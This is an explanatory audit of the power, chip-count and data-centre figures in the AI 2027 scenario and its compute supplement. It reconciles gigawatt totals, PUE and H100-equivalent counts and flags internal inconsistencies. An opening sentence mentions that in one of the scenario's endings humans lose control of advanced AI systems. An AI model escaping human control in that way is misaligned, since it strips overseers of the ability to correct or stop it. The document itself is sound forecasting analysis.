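# Checking the power and data-centre figures in the AI 2027 compute forecast

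## The scenario, its compute forecast and the units of power

*AI 2027* is a scenario that describes, month by month, how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. In the story, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research during 2027 and improve until they surpass people at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, humans lose control of these systems, and in the other, a small committee of officials and executives keeps control.

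AI 2027 uses fictional companies as its main actors to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American AI developer, three to nine months ahead of its rivals. DeepCent is the leading Chinese developer, and from mid-2026 it heads a national collective of Chinese AI companies. The Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) is a very large data centre that China builds for DeepCent at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which is real.

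The scenario's claims about computing hardware come from a separate compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). *Compute Forecast* estimates how many AI chips the world will produce through 2027, which companies will hold them, how the leading company will divide its chips among tasks, and how much money and electricity this will take. It puts the power needed in December 2027 at around 10 GW for the leading company and 60 GW for the world. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), or roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

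### How firmly the authors held the figures

Kokotajlo and colleagues warned readers that "much of this is guesswork", but they were more confident in some figures than in others. Dean gave each part of the supplement a status line. He labelled the parts on chip production, the distribution of chips among companies, automated AI research and industry metrics (training runs, costs, revenue and power) "uncertain but informed". He gave the part on how the leading company uses its chips a weaker label, "exploratory and uncertain". His summary groups the parts differently. It describes Sections 1 and 2, on production and distribution, as relatively independent of the AI 2027 story, and Sections 3, 4 and 5 as "far more conditional" on the story's rapid progress in AI capabilities. The main power projection is in Section 5.

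Dean's figures depend less on the story for the early years than for the late ones. He calculated the world total from a count of chips and an estimate of the power they need. For 2025 and 2026, he extended manufacturing trends to get the count. For 2027, he added an effect from the story, in which AI systems help to design chips. This raises the average new chip's performance per unit of area to 2.4 times that of Nvidia's H100, only about 9% more than the 2.2 times that the trend alone would give. The leading company's figure rests on more assumptions. Dean expected that company to start building its own data centres in late 2026, which he linked to revenue running at $50 billion a year by then.

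*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, also says in a box in its web edition that its forecast through 2026 is "substantially more grounded than what follows". That period was nearer, and the forecast for 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on extending straight lines through past data on compute (computing power), algorithms and test scores. For 2027 it adjusts those trends upwards, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research, and it treats as plausible that the year's events would unfold up to about five times slower or faster. The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises that begin at April 2027 in the scenario, the last period that feels to the organisers "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

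The year in the title, which is commonly misread, was the authors' modal (single most likely) year at publication for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match top human experts across intellectual work. A forecaster's median is the date by which they see a 50% chance that the event has happened, and it falls later than the mode when they give substantial weight to much later dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates than the team's previous update.

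In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. On that description, the authors expected reality to run slower about four times in five. An audit can fairly judge the power figures for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 as ordinary industry forecasts. The December 2027 figures belong partly to a fast case, so a shortfall against them would be weaker evidence against the authors' judgement.

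### Units of hardware, power and construction

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is an amount of AI hardware with the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI work in 2023 and 2024. Dean measures performance using total processing performance, a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H100 scores about 15,800. Dean leaves out any chip that scores below 4,000, which excludes ordinary processors and much older AI hardware. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research institute Epoch AI, defines the unit nearly the same way, by the peak performance of one H100.

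A count of H100e weights each chip by its performance relative to the H100. Dean rates Nvidia's later B200 at 2.5 times the H100, so a hall with 100,000 B200s holds 250,000 H100e. Idle chips count as much as busy ones. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a million H100e of new hardware needs less electricity than a million H100e of old hardware.

IT power is the power available to servers and networking. Facility power is the power for the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site that uses 30 MW on overheads for every 100 MW of IT power has a PUE of 1.3. Dean assumed that the leading company has an average PUE, but the text of the supplement gives no value for it. Companies often don't make clear which kind of power they are reporting either. OpenAI disclosed its total computing capacity in gigawatts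 in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets the figure as most likely IT power.

Peak power is the most that engineers expect the installed equipment to draw at any one moment. Average power is the energy a site uses over a period, divided by the length of the period. The load factor is average power divided by peak power. National statistics usually give energy in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and 1 TWh a year equals an average of about 0.114 GW. The scenario's dashboard for 2026 labels its figures "peak power", and Dean's table of chips has a column for "datacenter peak power usage". Both labels suggest peak facility power, so the figures should not be compared directly with a yearly energy total.

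Announced capacity is the size a company says a site or programme will reach, whether or not anyone has contracted, financed or started to build it. Delivered capacity has buildings, power, cooling and chips in place and can run. A site can have announced capacity but no delivered capacity. OpenAI announced that its Stargate data-centre site at Lordstown, Ohio, and a second site in Milam County could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027. A satellite image from February 2026 shows some cleared land at Lordstown but no large-scale data-centre construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts Lordstown's current capacity at 0 GW and its likely final size at no more than 0.3 GW.

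The same caution applies to the scenario. In mid-2026 of the story, the CDZ has enough power capacity for the largest single cluster of chips in the world. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that China is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it, so this power is not yet delivered capacity. OpenBrain's "cluster" is a network of campuses across the United States, joined by fibre cables. A campus here means one site, or a group of adjoining buildings, that runs as one data centre. OpenBrain's power should therefore be compared with a real company's total, not with that of any single campus.

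### One campus, several correct figures

This example uses a hypothetical campus with 1,000 MW of IT power at peak, an assumed PUE of 1.3 and an assumed load factor of 80%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power, peak | starting figure | 1,000 MW |
| Facility power, peak | 1,000 MW × 1.3 | 1,300 MW |
| IT power, average | 1,000 MW × 0.8 | 800 MW |
| Facility power, average | 1,300 MW × 0.8 | 1,040 MW |
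| Facility energy in a year | 1.04 GW × 8,760 hours | 9.1 TWh |

An engineer planning the grid connection can correctly call this a 1.3 GW site, and an analyst studying what the servers draw over a typical month can correctly call it a 0.8 GW site. If a forecast used the first figure and an auditor compared it with the second, the forecast would look 63% too high even though it contained no error.

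Announcements can widen the gap. If the owner has promised a second phase of the same size but has not started on it, the campus is 2.6 GW in the press release and 0.8 GW in the analyst's notes. Both figures are correct, even though the first is more than three times the second.

In the table, peak IT power (1,000 MW) and average facility power (1,040 MW) are almost equal because cooling overhead raises the average by about as much as idle time lowers it. With a PUE of 1.2 and a load factor of 60%, the average would be 720 MW. An auditor who confuses the two quantities may therefore get a reasonable answer for one site and a badly wrong one for the next.

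The calculation makes two simplifications, whose effects are small compared with the differences in the table. Operators normally calculate PUE from a full year's energy, but cooling uses the most power on the hottest days, so the real peak may exceed 1,300 MW. The calculation also applies the same load factor to servers and cooling, although some of the overhead continues when the servers are doing little work.

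### What power can check and what it cannot

Power is a useful check on a scenario like AI 2027 because it limits how many chips a site can run. Dividing the site's power by the approximate power each chip needs gives the upper limit. Even at the lowest requirement in Dean's forecast, 550 watts for each H100e, a 100 MW site could run no more than about 180,000 H100e. Too little power rules out a claim about compute, but enough power does not confirm one, because the chips may not have been installed yet.

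Power is also slow to build. Substations, turbines and transmission lines can take years to order and install, and The Information has reported that power for the most ambitious AI data centres is not coming online nearly as fast as it was announced. Because of these lead times, most of the large sites that will run in December 2027 should already be under construction at the end of 2026, so evidence about the final year of the forecast is available before that year begins.

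Much of that evidence is visible from outside. A large data centre needs rows of chillers to remove heat, and these show up in satellite images. Epoch AI combines the images with permit documents and hardware specifications to estimate the capacity of individual sites, and considers the margins of error surprisingly narrow. It judged from a September 2025 image that two buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were likely to be fully operational. The method most directly estimates the peak power that the engineers designed for, so working out the average draw still requires a meter reading or an assumption.

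Satellite images don't show what the chips in a data centre are doing. They could be training a new model, running experiments, answering customers or recommending videos, and Dean estimated that in 2024 Google and Meta used only around 30% of their AI hardware to develop AGI. The building's owner may not be its user either, as OpenAI rents most of its capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A power audit can therefore check almost none of the supplement's forecast of how OpenBrain divides its compute.

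Model capability is a separate matter. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and found that compute had grown mostly on pace with the scenario, while quantitative progress overall ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI systems repair faults in real software, the project had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best system reached 74.5%. Seven of the fifteen graded predictions were about compute, but the project chose not to let them dominate the overall grade because most of its uncertainty about AI timelines concerns how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

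## List the scenario's power figures and find where they disagree

AI 2027's power figures are spread across two documents. Some are in the yearly table and the summary of Dean's compute supplement. Others are in the AI Futures Project's scenario, in a box of metrics for 2026 and in notes to individual chapters. The table below collects them.

| Whose power | Date | Figure | Place in the text | What it measures |
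|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2023 | 5 GW | Supplement, yearly table | AI data-centre power requirement |
| World | 2024 | 9 GW | Supplement, yearly table | Same |
| World | 2025 | 15 GW | Supplement, yearly table | Same |
| World | 2026 | 29 GW | Supplement, yearly table | Same |
| World | 2027 | 62 GW | Supplement, yearly table | Same |
| World | 2026 | 38 GW | Scenario, 2026 box | Peak power of AI |
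| World | December 2027 | 60 GW | Supplement, summary | Power used by AI |
| United States | During 2025 | Over 5 GW added | Scenario, note to early 2026 | Increase in AI power draw |
| United States | 2026 | 33 GW | Scenario, 2026 box | AI's part of 1.34 TW of capacity |
| United States | December 2027 | 50 GW | Supplement, summary | AI's part of 1.35 TW of capacity |
| OpenBrain | Late 2025 | 2 GW | Scenario, note to late 2025 | Power draw online |
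| OpenBrain | Through 2026 | At least 4 GW | Same note | Construction to "at least double" the 2 GW |
| OpenBrain | 2026 | 6 GW | Scenario, 2026 box | Peak power requirement |
| OpenBrain | December 2027 | About 10 GW | Supplement, summary | Power used by the leading company |
| CDZ | February 2027 | 2 GW | Scenario, note to that month | Power draw |
| CDZ | August 2027 | 4 GW | Scenario, note to that month | Power draw |

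The supplement's yearly figures are for the end of each year. Its table lists 4 million H100e for 2023 and 8.5 million for 2024, the same numbers Dean gave for the world's stock at the end of those years. The 2026 box doesn't specify a month, but it comes at the end of the chapter on late 2026, so its figures are most likely for the end of that year.

The box labels only the world and OpenBrain figures "peak power". The notes use "power draw", which could mean peak or average power. None of the labels clearly means average power or IT power alone, so the most reasonable reading of every figure is peak facility power.

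The AI Futures Project's PDF edition repeats the notes on OpenBrain's 2 GW, the American increase of over 5 GW and the CDZ's 2 GW unchanged. But the text of its late-2026 chapter has no metrics box, so people who quote "the scenario" for 2026 may be working from different material.

Some small gaps come from rounding. The supplement lists both 62 GW and 60 GW for the world in 2027. Its summary puts 50 GW at around 3.5% of American power capacity, although 50 GW is 3.7% of 1.35 TW (1,350 GW). The gaps for 2026 are too large to come from rounding.

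### The world total for 2026

For the end of 2026, the box's 38 GW is 31% above the supplement's 29 GW. Counting cooling in only one figure could explain the gap, because a PUE of 1.3 turns 29 GW of IT power into 38 GW of facility power, but the 2027 figures are evidence against this. If the yearly table showed IT power, its 62 GW for 2027 would become about 81 GW for whole sites, while the summary lists 60 GW. The summary's figure could also be IT power, but Dean compares it with the capacity of the American power system, which has to supply the cooling too.

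A difference in dates could explain the disagreement, but it fits poorly. The supplement's world total more than doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. At a steady growth rate, it would pass 38 GW in early May 2027, about four months after the period the box covers.

The best reason to prefer 29 GW to 38 GW is that it fits the chip counts better. Newer chips need less power for the same performance, so the average power per H100e should fall during 2026. The figures for the end of 2025 (15 GW and 18 million H100e) give an average of about 830 W. Dean expected 40 million H100e in the world at the end of 2026, so the average would fall to 725 W with 29 GW but rise to 950 W with 38 GW.

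### OpenBrain's hardware

The scenario and the supplement also disagree about how much hardware OpenBrain has. A note by the AI Futures Project gives it 2.5 million H100e in late 2025. In the supplement, the leading company has 9% of a world stock of 18 million H100e between July 2025 and February 2026, which is 1.6 million. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. At the supplement's expected growth rate for the leading company, 3.4 times a year, that becomes 1.56 million at the end of 2025, almost the same number.

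The supplement gives a figure of 750 W per H100e in 2025. At that rate, 2.5 million H100e need 1.9 GW, close to the note's 2 GW, while 1.6 million need only 1.2 GW. The two texts have fairly similar figures for power per H100e, so the gap in total power comes from the number of H100e.

The 6 GW in the 2026 box is also more than the supplement's hardware would draw. The next table applies the supplement's 700 W for 2026 to the leading company's hardware in each period. The row for the end of 2026 is an interpolation that uses 15% of the world's 40 million H100e.

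| Period | Leading company's H100e | Peak facility power at 700 W each |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2026 | 4 million | 2.8 GW |
| End of 2026 | About 6 million | About 4.2 GW |
| Average for January to March 2027 | 7 million | 4.9 GW |
| Average for April to June 2027 | 9 million | 6.3 GW |

6 GW would run 8.6 million H100e at 700 W each. The leading company doesn't have that many until the second quarter of 2027. It may reach 6 GW even later, because the supplement's figure for 2027 is only 550 W per H100e, and some of the hardware in use by then would be new.

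### Whether 6 GW is a share of 38 GW

OpenBrain's 6 GW is 15.8% of the box's 38 GW world total, which is consistent with its expected share. The supplement gives the leading company 14% of the world's compute from April 2026 to March 2027 and 16% from March to August 2027, so about 15% would be reasonable for December 2026. Either 15% or 16% of 38 GW rounds to 6 GW, while 14% is 5.3 GW, which rounds to 5 GW.

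However, Dean more likely calculated the world total from OpenBrain's power. In the part of the supplement on industry metrics, he describes first working out the leading company's power from the chips he expected it to use, then deriving the world total by assuming that the company's PUE was average. Dividing 6 GW by 16% gives 37.5 GW, which rounds to 38 GW.

The 6 GW may come from the scenario's dollar figures. The note on late 2025 puts OpenBrain's spending so far at $100 billion, and the 2026 box values its active compute at $200 billion. At the supplement's 2026 price of $20,000 per H100e, the extra $100 billion would buy 5 million H100e, bringing the total to 7.5 million. At 700 W each, the new H100e would need 3.5 GW. Adding the original 2 GW gives 5.5 GW, or about 6 GW.

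If this reconstruction is right, the scenario starts OpenBrain at a larger size than the supplement does and keeps it larger through 2026. Its 7.5 million H100e would be 19% of the world's 40 million. Dividing its power by a 16% share would then give too high a world total, while dividing 5.5 GW by 19% gives 29 GW, the supplement's figure. AI 2027 does not show this calculation, so it is an inference. The 6 GW and 38 GW figures are probably not independent forecasts, whichever came first, so an audit that found both too high would have found one error.

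### Comparing OpenBrain with a company

All of OpenBrain's power figures in the scenario are totals for its network of campuses. In the March 2027 chapter, the AI Futures Project describes three huge data centres that produce training data and two more that update the model. An auditor can compare the 2 GW figure for late 2025 with OpenAI's company-wide 1.9 GW for 2025, given in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, after allowing for the difference between IT and facility power.

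It is also uncertain which company "OpenBrain" represents. Dean modelled a single leader because he expected a lead in AI development to compound, but he notes that readers can apply his projections to the top one to three AI companies. He assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leader in 2027. If another developer has more power at the end of 2026, an audit should use that developer's total.

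### The United States figures

The American figures are 87% of the world figures in 2026 (33 of 38 GW) and 83% in December 2027 (50 of 60 GW). The pattern is similar during 2025, when the American figure rises by over 5 GW and the supplement's world total rises by 6 GW.

These proportions are close to the share of the world's AI hardware that American companies own. In Dean's projection for 2027, that share is 87%: Microsoft, Google and Amazon own 18% each, Meta and xAI own 9% each, the leading company owns 6%, and the rest of the United States owns 9% in total. His estimates for the end of 2024 put the American share at 82%.

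American cloud companies also run data centres abroad, which draw on other countries' grids, so ownership does not reliably show where the power is used. Yet the box compares its 33 GW with the capacity of the American power system. The supplement does not explain how the American figures were calculated, so their match with ownership may be a coincidence. If they are based on ownership, they overstate the power that AI needs inside the United States.

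The AI Futures Project's scenario also gives a lower American share, with all American companies together having 70% of the world's compute in August 2027. This figure may include hardware that the companies rent rather than own, so it does not directly contradict the ownership figures. With a world total of 60 GW, a 70% share would be 42 GW instead of 50 GW.

### The 5.4 GW figure and the 100 million chips

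Dave Friedman, who writes a Substack newsletter, read the scenario as giving OpenBrain 100 million H100e and a continuous draw of 70 GW in 2027. A reader objected in the comments that OpenBrain had only about 14 million H100e, 18% of a world stock of 80 million. The reader added that the supplement's section on power requirements put the leading company at 5.4 GW in December 2027.

The reader was right about the hardware, but the scenario contains the same error Friedman made. In a note to its September 2027 chapter, the AI Futures Project says "the project" has 100 million H100e and uses that number in a calculation. The supplement gives the leading company an average of 12 million in the third quarter of 2027, and the whole world does not reach 100 million until the end of the year. An audit should therefore disregard the note.

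The 5.4 GW is harder to explain. The reader suggested it was an average and tested this with the supplement's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips, each of which has six times the performance of an H100 and needs about 3,300 W at peak. Supplying 14 million H100e would take 2.3 million Rubin chips, which would draw 7.7 GW at peak. An average of 5.4 GW would therefore mean a load factor of 70%.

That load factor is plausible, but 14 million H100e is the leading company's average for August to December. At the end of December, the company has 18% of 100 million H100e, which is 18 million H100e or 3 million Rubin chips, with a peak of 9.9 GW. This agrees with the 10 GW in Dean's summary. If the peak for the same hardware were 5.4 GW, each H100e would have only 300 W, far below the supplement's lowest figure of 550 W.

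The supplement's current text does not contain a power figure of 5.4 GW, and its chart of power projections is an image with no list of values. The reader may have seen an earlier version of the supplement, or may have taken the value for an earlier month from the chart. At 550 W each, 5.4 GW would run 9.8 million H100e, which is the number the leading company has around the middle of 2027. Whether Dean revised the figure is unresolved, but archived copies from April 2025 and the full spreadsheet model linked from the supplement might show this.

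The same reader reported that the authors had confirmed in a public Q&A that their cost estimates include cooling and infrastructure. This is about money, so it only weakly supports reading the power figures as facility power.

### The figures to test

All the figures below are for peak facility power.

| Whose power | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15 GW | 29 GW, with 38 GW as a second test | 60 GW in December |
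| United States | Over 5 GW added in the year | 25 to 33 GW | 50 GW in December |
| OpenBrain | 2 GW, with 1.2 GW as a second test | 4 to 6 GW | 10 GW in December |
| CDZ | No figure | No figure | 2 GW in February, 4 GW in August |

For the world at the end of 2026, 29 GW should be the main figure to test because it fits the supplement's chip count. The scenario's box gives 38 GW, which should be judged separately. A real total of 30 GW would support the supplement and show that the box was too high. A total well below 29 GW would show that both figures were too high.

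The American figures for 2026 range from 25 GW (87% of 29 GW) to the 33 GW in the box. Both may count power by who owns it rather than where it is, so a real total somewhat below 25 GW inside the United States would be weak evidence against the chip forecast. The 50 GW figure for December 2027 may also reflect ownership, but it is the only American figure for that date.

The only published power figure for OpenBrain in late 2025 is 2 GW, so it comes first. The 1.2 GW figure is calculated from the chips in the supplement. Comparing a real company that missed 2 GW against it shows whether the company still kept pace with the supplement. When the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions, it released a spreadsheet of all the quantitative predictions and their outcomes, which an auditor can check for the project's own reading of the figures.

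The range for OpenBrain's power at the end of 2026 is 4 to 6 GW. The plan to at least double 2 GW supports the lower limit, as does the 4.2 GW that the supplement's hardware would need. The upper limit comes from the box. For December 2027, the audit should use 10 GW, not 5.4 GW, because the published summary and the supplement's chip figures both lead to 10 GW.

The CDZ's two power figures do not conflict. They work out to 1,000 W per H100e in February 2027 and 800 W in August. Both are higher than the supplement's world figures, which is reasonable for a site with many older, less efficient chips. The scenario gives no power figure for the site in 2026, but in mid-2026 it puts China at least a year from filling the capacity already in place. The site draws 2 GW by February 2027 and should still have room then, so its mid-2026 capacity must be more than 2 GW.

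## Rebuild the power figures from the chip forecast

Dean calculated his power figures from a forecast of how many AI chips factories would make each year. He converted the chips into H100e, added up the years and multiplied the total by a figure for power per H100e. Repeating these steps takes only a calculator and shows which assumptions each power figure depends on.

### From chip area to H100e

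The calculation multiplies two inputs to get the H100e produced in a year. The first is the area of AI chips the world makes that year, measured in H100-sized chips. The second is performance density, the average new chip's performance per unit of area relative to the H100.

| Year | Chip area (H100-sized chips) | Performance density (H100 = 1) | H100e produced | H100e in use at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
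| 2023 | 3M | 0.66 | 2M | 4M |
| 2024 | 5.5M | 0.9 | 5M | 8.5M |
| 2025 | 9M | 1.22 | 11M | 18M |
| 2026 | 16M | 1.64 | 25M | 40M |
| 2027 | 25M | 2.4 | 60M | 100M |

In 2025, for example, 9 million times 1.22 is about 11 million. The largest mismatch is in 2026, when the product is 26 million instead of 25 million, probably because of rounding.

Chip area grows by about 1.65 times a year. Dean expected two production steps to limit this growth: advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory. He assumed that the raw capacity of both would double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He did not expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer. Performance density grows by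 1.35 times a year, which continues a historical trend.

Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25. This is the growth rate of yearly production. The stock grows at the same rate only after production has grown steadily for some time. The difference is small here, since the stock rises from 8.5 million to 100 million in three years, a factor of 2.27 a year.

The stock also has to exclude retired chips. Dean assumed that chips last roughly four years and that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023. Adding those 2 million to production from 2023 through 2027 gives 105 million. Removing the 4 million made before 2024 leaves 101 million, close to the printed 100 million. The 2026 figure fits less well, because chips made from 2023 to 2026 add up to 43 million H100e and the table has 40 million.

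### From H100e to gigawatts

Dean's power requirement for each H100e falls from 1,300 W in 2023 to 550 W in 2027. He based this on a trend in which chips do 1.26 times as much work per watt each year. In his figures, efficiency improves by about 24% a year on average, but the gain is 7% from 2025 to 2026 and 27% from 2026 to 2027.

For 2027, multiplying the stock of 100 million H100e by that year's power requirement of 550 W each gives 55 GW. The printed total is 62 GW, and the gap is too large to come from rounding.

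The gap closes if each chip keeps the power requirement of the year it was made. At the end of 2027, the 60 million H100e made that year need 33 GW at 550 W each. The 25 million from 2026 need 17.5 GW at 700 W, and the 11 million from 2025 need 8.25 GW at 750 W. The remaining 4 million, from 2024, need 4 GW at 1,000 W. The total is 62.75 GW.

The next table repeats both calculations for every year. It applies 1,300 W to all hardware made before 2024.

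| Year end | Power per H100e in that year | Whole stock at that value | Weighted by year of production | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,300 W | 5.2 GW | 5.2 GW | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 1,000 W | 8.5 GW | 9.6 GW | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 750 W | 13.5 GW | 15.9 GW | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 700 W | 28.0 GW | 29.8 GW | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 550 W | 55.0 GW | 62.8 GW | 62 GW |

Dropping the decimals from the weighted results gives all five printed totals. The match may be partly luck, because the inputs are rounded. Either method comes close to 29 GW for 2026, but only the weighted method comes close to the printed total for 2027.

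The power requirement in Dean's table is therefore for hardware made in that year, although its label, "Total datacenter power requirement per H100e", could suggest an average for everything in use. That average is higher, for example 620 W at the end of 2027. The 550 W figure applies to a new hall full of 2027 chips, and the 620 W figure applies to the world total. Dividing the world total of 62 GW by 550 W would give 113 million H100e, 13% more than the forecast contains.

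The same correction applies to the leading company. Its 18 million H100e in December 2027 would need 9.9 GW if all its chips were new, but 11.2 GW at the world average power per H100e. Both results fit the "around 10GW" in the supplement's summary.

Estimating power from the headline growth rates gives too low a figure. Dividing compute growth (2.25 times a year) by efficiency growth (1.26 times a year) gives power growth of 1.79 times a year, which would turn 9 GW at the end of 2024 into 51 GW three years later. The printed totals grow by 1.9 times a year because older chips stay in use and, after 2024, even new chips improve by only about 22% a year, less than the 26% trend.

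The imprecise 2026 stock figure affects power more than compute, because the missing chips are old. Keeping the other 3 million H100e in use would add about 3.6 GW and bring the 2026 total to 33 GW, still well below the 38 GW in the scenario's metrics box.

### Power per chip, forecast and actual

Dean based the power requirements on three generations of Nvidia chips. The last column below is his figure multiplied by 72, the number of chips in Nvidia's current large racks, for easier comparison with a rack's specifications.

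| Chip | Performance (H100 = 1) | Peak data-centre power per chip | Power per H100e | Power for 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1,000 W | 1,000 W | Not applicable |
| B200 | 2.5 | 1,700 W | 680 W | 122 kW |
| Rubin | 6 | About 3,300 W | 550 W | 238 kW |

The 1,000 W figure for the H100 is too low for peak power at a real site. Nvidia rates the chip alone at up to 700 W. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to account for other processors, network switches and storage, which gives 1,274 W of IT power per H100. Epoch AI bases this ratio on the specifications of Nvidia's DGX H100 server.

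Other evidence gives slightly higher figures. SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, a 2024 study by a chip research firm, equates about 10 GW of IT capacity with 7.3 million H100s, or 1,370 W each. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had 278 MW of IT power capacity in February 2025. Dean credited xAI with about 200,000 H100s around then, which gives 1,390 W each. The Colossus estimate is the roughest of the three, because the cluster was still expanding and a site can have power before it has all its chips.

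These figures all cover IT power only and do not include cooling. Epoch AI cites a United States report on data-centre energy use that gives an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in 2023. At that PUE, 1,274 W of IT power becomes about 1,450 W of facility power, 45% more than Dean assumed.

This error matters most for the early years. If all the hardware made in 2024 needed 1,450 W per H100e, the weighted total for the end of 2025 would rise from 15.9 GW to 18.1 GW. The total for 2027 would rise by only 1.8 GW, or about 3%. Most of the 2024 chips would still be in use then, but the total would be much larger. These increases are upper estimates because about 40% of 2024 production came from Google and other makers, whose chips have different power needs. Still, finding 18 GW of AI power at the end of 2025 would not show that the world had more chips than forecast.

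The B200 figure is closer to the shipped hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a power draw of more than 100 kW for a GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips of this generation. With a PUE of 1.14, Dean's 1,700 W per chip implies 107 kW of IT power for the rack, which is consistent with Epoch's figure, but that figure is a lower limit. A rack that drew 120 kW would need about 760 W of facility power per H100e, 12% above Dean's figure.

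The same method works for the GB300, a later version of the rack. If its power draw rises faster than its processing performance, its power per H100e goes up, even if its extra memory lets it serve customers faster.

The Rubin figure had the weakest basis when Dean published it. He calculated the 3,300 W himself by assuming that Rubin would be 25% more energy-efficient than the B200, and he had not yet included the details Nvidia announced in March 2025. His performance figure is also slightly inconsistent. He attributed a gain of about 2.4 times over the B200 to a chip 1.2 times as large, a 1.7 times gain from the manufacturing process and a 1.1 times gain from other improvements. Those factors multiply to only 2.24, which would make Rubin worth 5.6 H100s and raise its power requirement to about 590 W per H100e.

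For a 72-chip Vera Rubin rack, the figures to test are therefore 208 kW of IT power, again with a PUE of 1.14, and six times the H100's performance per chip. The performance comparison needs to use the same numerical precision for both chips. Chip makers often advertise speeds for 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, while Dean's chip comparison uses 16-bit numbers, so dividing an advertised 4-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed would give far too many H100e.

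The forecast also assumes different hardware for 2026 in different rows. The average new chip has a performance density of 1.64, above the B200's 1.25 (2.5 times the performance on twice the area), but its power requirement of 700 W per H100e is slightly worse than the B200's 680 W. If these denser chips were also more efficient, the 25 million H100e made in 2026 would need less power than the forecast assumes.

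### Whether the figures include cooling

Dean's labels and his reference to PUE suggest that the power figures cover the whole facility. Two notes in the supplement mention cooling, but they apply to the cost and spending rows. The cost per H100e excludes cooling, while total data-centre spending includes it. For 2026, 25 million H100e at $20,000 each cost $500 billion, which leaves $100 billion of the $600 billion total for cooling and other infrastructure.

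In the authors' public question session on Astral Codex Ten, a reader asked whether the cost of running the chips accounted for cooling. The reply put capital spending at about $2 trillion worldwide by the end of 2027: $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. These amounts match the supplement's row for total spending, so they include cooling. It is unclear from the reply whether the power per chip includes it too.

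It also put AI data centres at 3.5% of American "energy" at the end of 2027, whereas the supplement compares them with power capacity. The two percentages differ because power plants do not all run at full output all year, so data centres that run around the clock take a larger share of the country's energy than of its capacity.

The labels are the best evidence, and they suggest that the totals are facility power. The H100 figure is hard to reconcile with this, because 1,000 W does not cover even the servers at peak. Dean most likely meant to include cooling but started from a figure that was too low.

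If he left out cooling, adding it would raise the 62 GW modestly for new sites, to 68 to 74 GW. That range assumes a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2, which the consultancy Analysys Mason (2026) gives for newer AI infrastructure, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for efficient air-cooled facilities.

### How far the 2027 total can move

The table below shows the effect of raising or lowering the average power requirement for the whole stock by 20%. The first three rows keep the number of chips fixed, and the last two keep the gigawatts fixed.

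| Case | H100e in use | Average power per H100e | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100M | 620 W | 62 GW |
| Each H100e needs 20% more | 100M | 744 W | 74 GW |
| Each H100e needs 20% less | 100M | 496 W | 50 GW |
| Same power, 20% more for each H100e | 83M | 744 W | 62 GW |
| Same power, 20% less for each H100e | 125M | 496 W | 62 GW |

A measured total of 62 GW could therefore correspond to anywhere from 83 million to 125 million H100e. The forecast would look exactly right on power across that range, even though the high end has about 50% more computing hardware than the low end.

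An error in the power requirement of the 2027 chips alone has a smaller effect. Those chips account for 33 GW of the total, so making their requirement 20% higher or lower changes the total by 6.6 GW, to about 69 or 56 GW.

If a chip generation arrives late, a forecast could easily be right on gigawatts and wrong on compute. Suppose Rubin arrived a year late and companies filled the same 33 GW of new data centres with B200s. At 680 W per H100e, they would get 49 million H100e instead of 60 million. The world would still draw about 62 GW but have 89 million H100e. An auditor can catch this error only by counting chips separately, from sales and shipments, and comparing the count with the power.

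The power needed also depends on the mix of chips. Dean assumed that Nvidia's progress is a good guide to the rest of the market, since most of its rivals depend on the same manufacturing advances. A country with less efficient domestic chips, such as China, needs more power for the same number of H100e.

### How Friedman reached 70 GW

In his essay auditing the figures, Friedman multiplies correctly but mistakenly assigns all of the world's hardware to one company. His 70 GW for 100 million H100e works out to 700 W each. As an estimate for the whole world at the end of 2027, 70 GW would have been only 13% above the printed 62 GW.

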